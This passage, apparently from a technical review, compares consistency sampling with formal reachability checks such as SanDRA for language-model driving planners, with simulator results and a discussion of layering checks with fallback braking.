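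In the highway scene, the time to collision is about 1.8 seconds. If all five samples are "accelerate", a consistency check passes the command, but the rule rejects it because accelerating raises the closing speed. The rule would also reject "idle" if all five samples agreed on it, and it would allow "decelerate" even if only one sample chose it.

The rule isn't very subtle. It would allow a move to the right lane, where the time to collision is 2.9 seconds, although the move only delays the problem. With a limit of 1.5 seconds, it would also have let the car accelerate, because the 1.8-second figure leaves out the length of the cars.

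### Checking everything the other cars might do

SanDRA replaces the single number with a calculation of where the cars could go. The language model ranks three commands, each a combination of speed and lane, and a program translates each command into temporal logic. For example, "Accelerate" becomes "the acceleration is above 0.2 metres per second squared at every moment". The program then computes every position and speed the car could reach under that formula, and removes those that overlap with another vehicle. If nothing is left at some point in the next few seconds, the command is unsafe and the program tries the next one. If all three fail, the car brakes.

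In one example, a car approaches a city junction and the user has asked it to drive faster. GPT-4o's first choice is to accelerate into the right lane. That maneuver would leave the car with no collision-free position after 2.4 seconds, so the program rejects it. The program also rejects the second choice and accepts the third, which is to slow down in the same lane.

Lin and colleagues compared SanDRA with DiLu in the highway simulator. One version predicts only the likeliest movement of each surrounding car, and another allows for every movement within assumed physical and legal limits. Either can also enforce traffic rules, such as keeping a safe distance. The success rates are for 30 runs per setting, and the last two columns are for the lightest traffic:

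| Planner | Four lanes, lighter traffic | Four lanes, dense | Five lanes, dense | Distance driven | Steps spent on fallback braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93% | 53% | 77% | 117 m | – |
| SanDRA, likeliest movements | 83% | 73% | 83% | 114 m | 7% |
| The same, with traffic rules | 100% | 97% | 100% | 84 m | 25% |
| SanDRA, all movements | 100% | 100% | 100% | 114 m | 4% |
| The same, with traffic rules | 100% | 100% | 100% | 86 m | 26% |

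With weak predictions, the check did slightly worse than DiLu in lighter traffic, with 25 successes to DiLu's 28, but that difference could easily be chance. When the predictions covered all movements, there were no collisions. This is strong evidence that the calculation works as designed, but because each run lasted only six seconds, it is weak evidence about an hour of driving.

The check took 0.033 seconds on average. Checking all 12 combinations of speed and lane without a language model took longer, but less time than the language model needed to answer. A car could therefore have a complete list of safe commands before its planner answered, and would need the planner only to choose among them.

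Strict rules also have a price. Even if both cars in the highway scene could brake at 6 metres per second squared, and the planner's car reacted within 0.4 seconds, the safe distance would be

$$\frac{24.78^2-19.48^2}{2\times 6}+0.4\times 24.78\approx 29\ \text{metres}$$

The actual gap is much smaller than that, so no command can satisfy the rule from the start and the car has to brake. Many test runs began this way, which is why the versions with traffic rules covered about a quarter less distance.

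### What a written rule leaves out

Consistency checks are worth keeping because external checks work only for problems that someone has described. SanDRA's proof covers only the cars in its data, so it does not account for a car that a camera misses. A rule against collisions does not rule out driving past the burning vehicle in Waymo's example, because the lanes beside it are clear. If some sampled plans drive past and others turn around, the disagreement flags the situation as unusual even though nobody wrote a rule about fires. Networks under attack are even harder to describe, and the framework of Hammar and colleagues assumes that no exact model exists.

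This is a good reason to keep both kinds of check, but not to rely on them equally. A working rule always stops the collision it describes. Disagreement may flag an unforeseen problem, but the tests above don't show how often it does.

### Putting the layers in order

A layered system can run the fast and certain checks on every command and save the slow ones for when there is time. In a car, a program first confirms that the output is a valid command, and a collision check then accepts or rejects it. The faster Alpamayo takes 0.151 seconds and SanDRA takes 0.033, which together fit comfortably within the highway scene's 0.36 seconds. If the command passes and nothing is close, the system can draw more samples, slow down if they disagree, and request help from a remote operator if the disagreement lasts. A fallback controller, preferably with its own sensors, takes over whenever no command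 passes.

As with two models, two layers help most if they miss different errors. If a consistency check catches nothing that the collision check misses, it adds only false alarms. Both could fail if the description omits a car.

Several studies found that combining signals helps. A video monitor caught many of the failures that STAC missed because the robot acted consistently, but it also raised more false alarms. Abstention reduced hallucinated actions in the tests by Hammar and colleagues.

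Other layers added little. When SanDRA already allowed for every movement of the surrounding cars, there were no collisions left for traffic rules to prevent. Adding the rules did raise the number of steps that were both safe and legal, from 16.5 to 20.8 out of 30 in the lightest traffic. Writing the same rules into the prompt barely changed the planner's choices. Gao and colleagues found that fine-tuning and looking ahead mattered much more than their third layer, which compares predicted security alerts with real ones and corrects the planner's picture of the attack. They suspect that the test plans, at about five actions each, were too short for that picture to become badly wrong.
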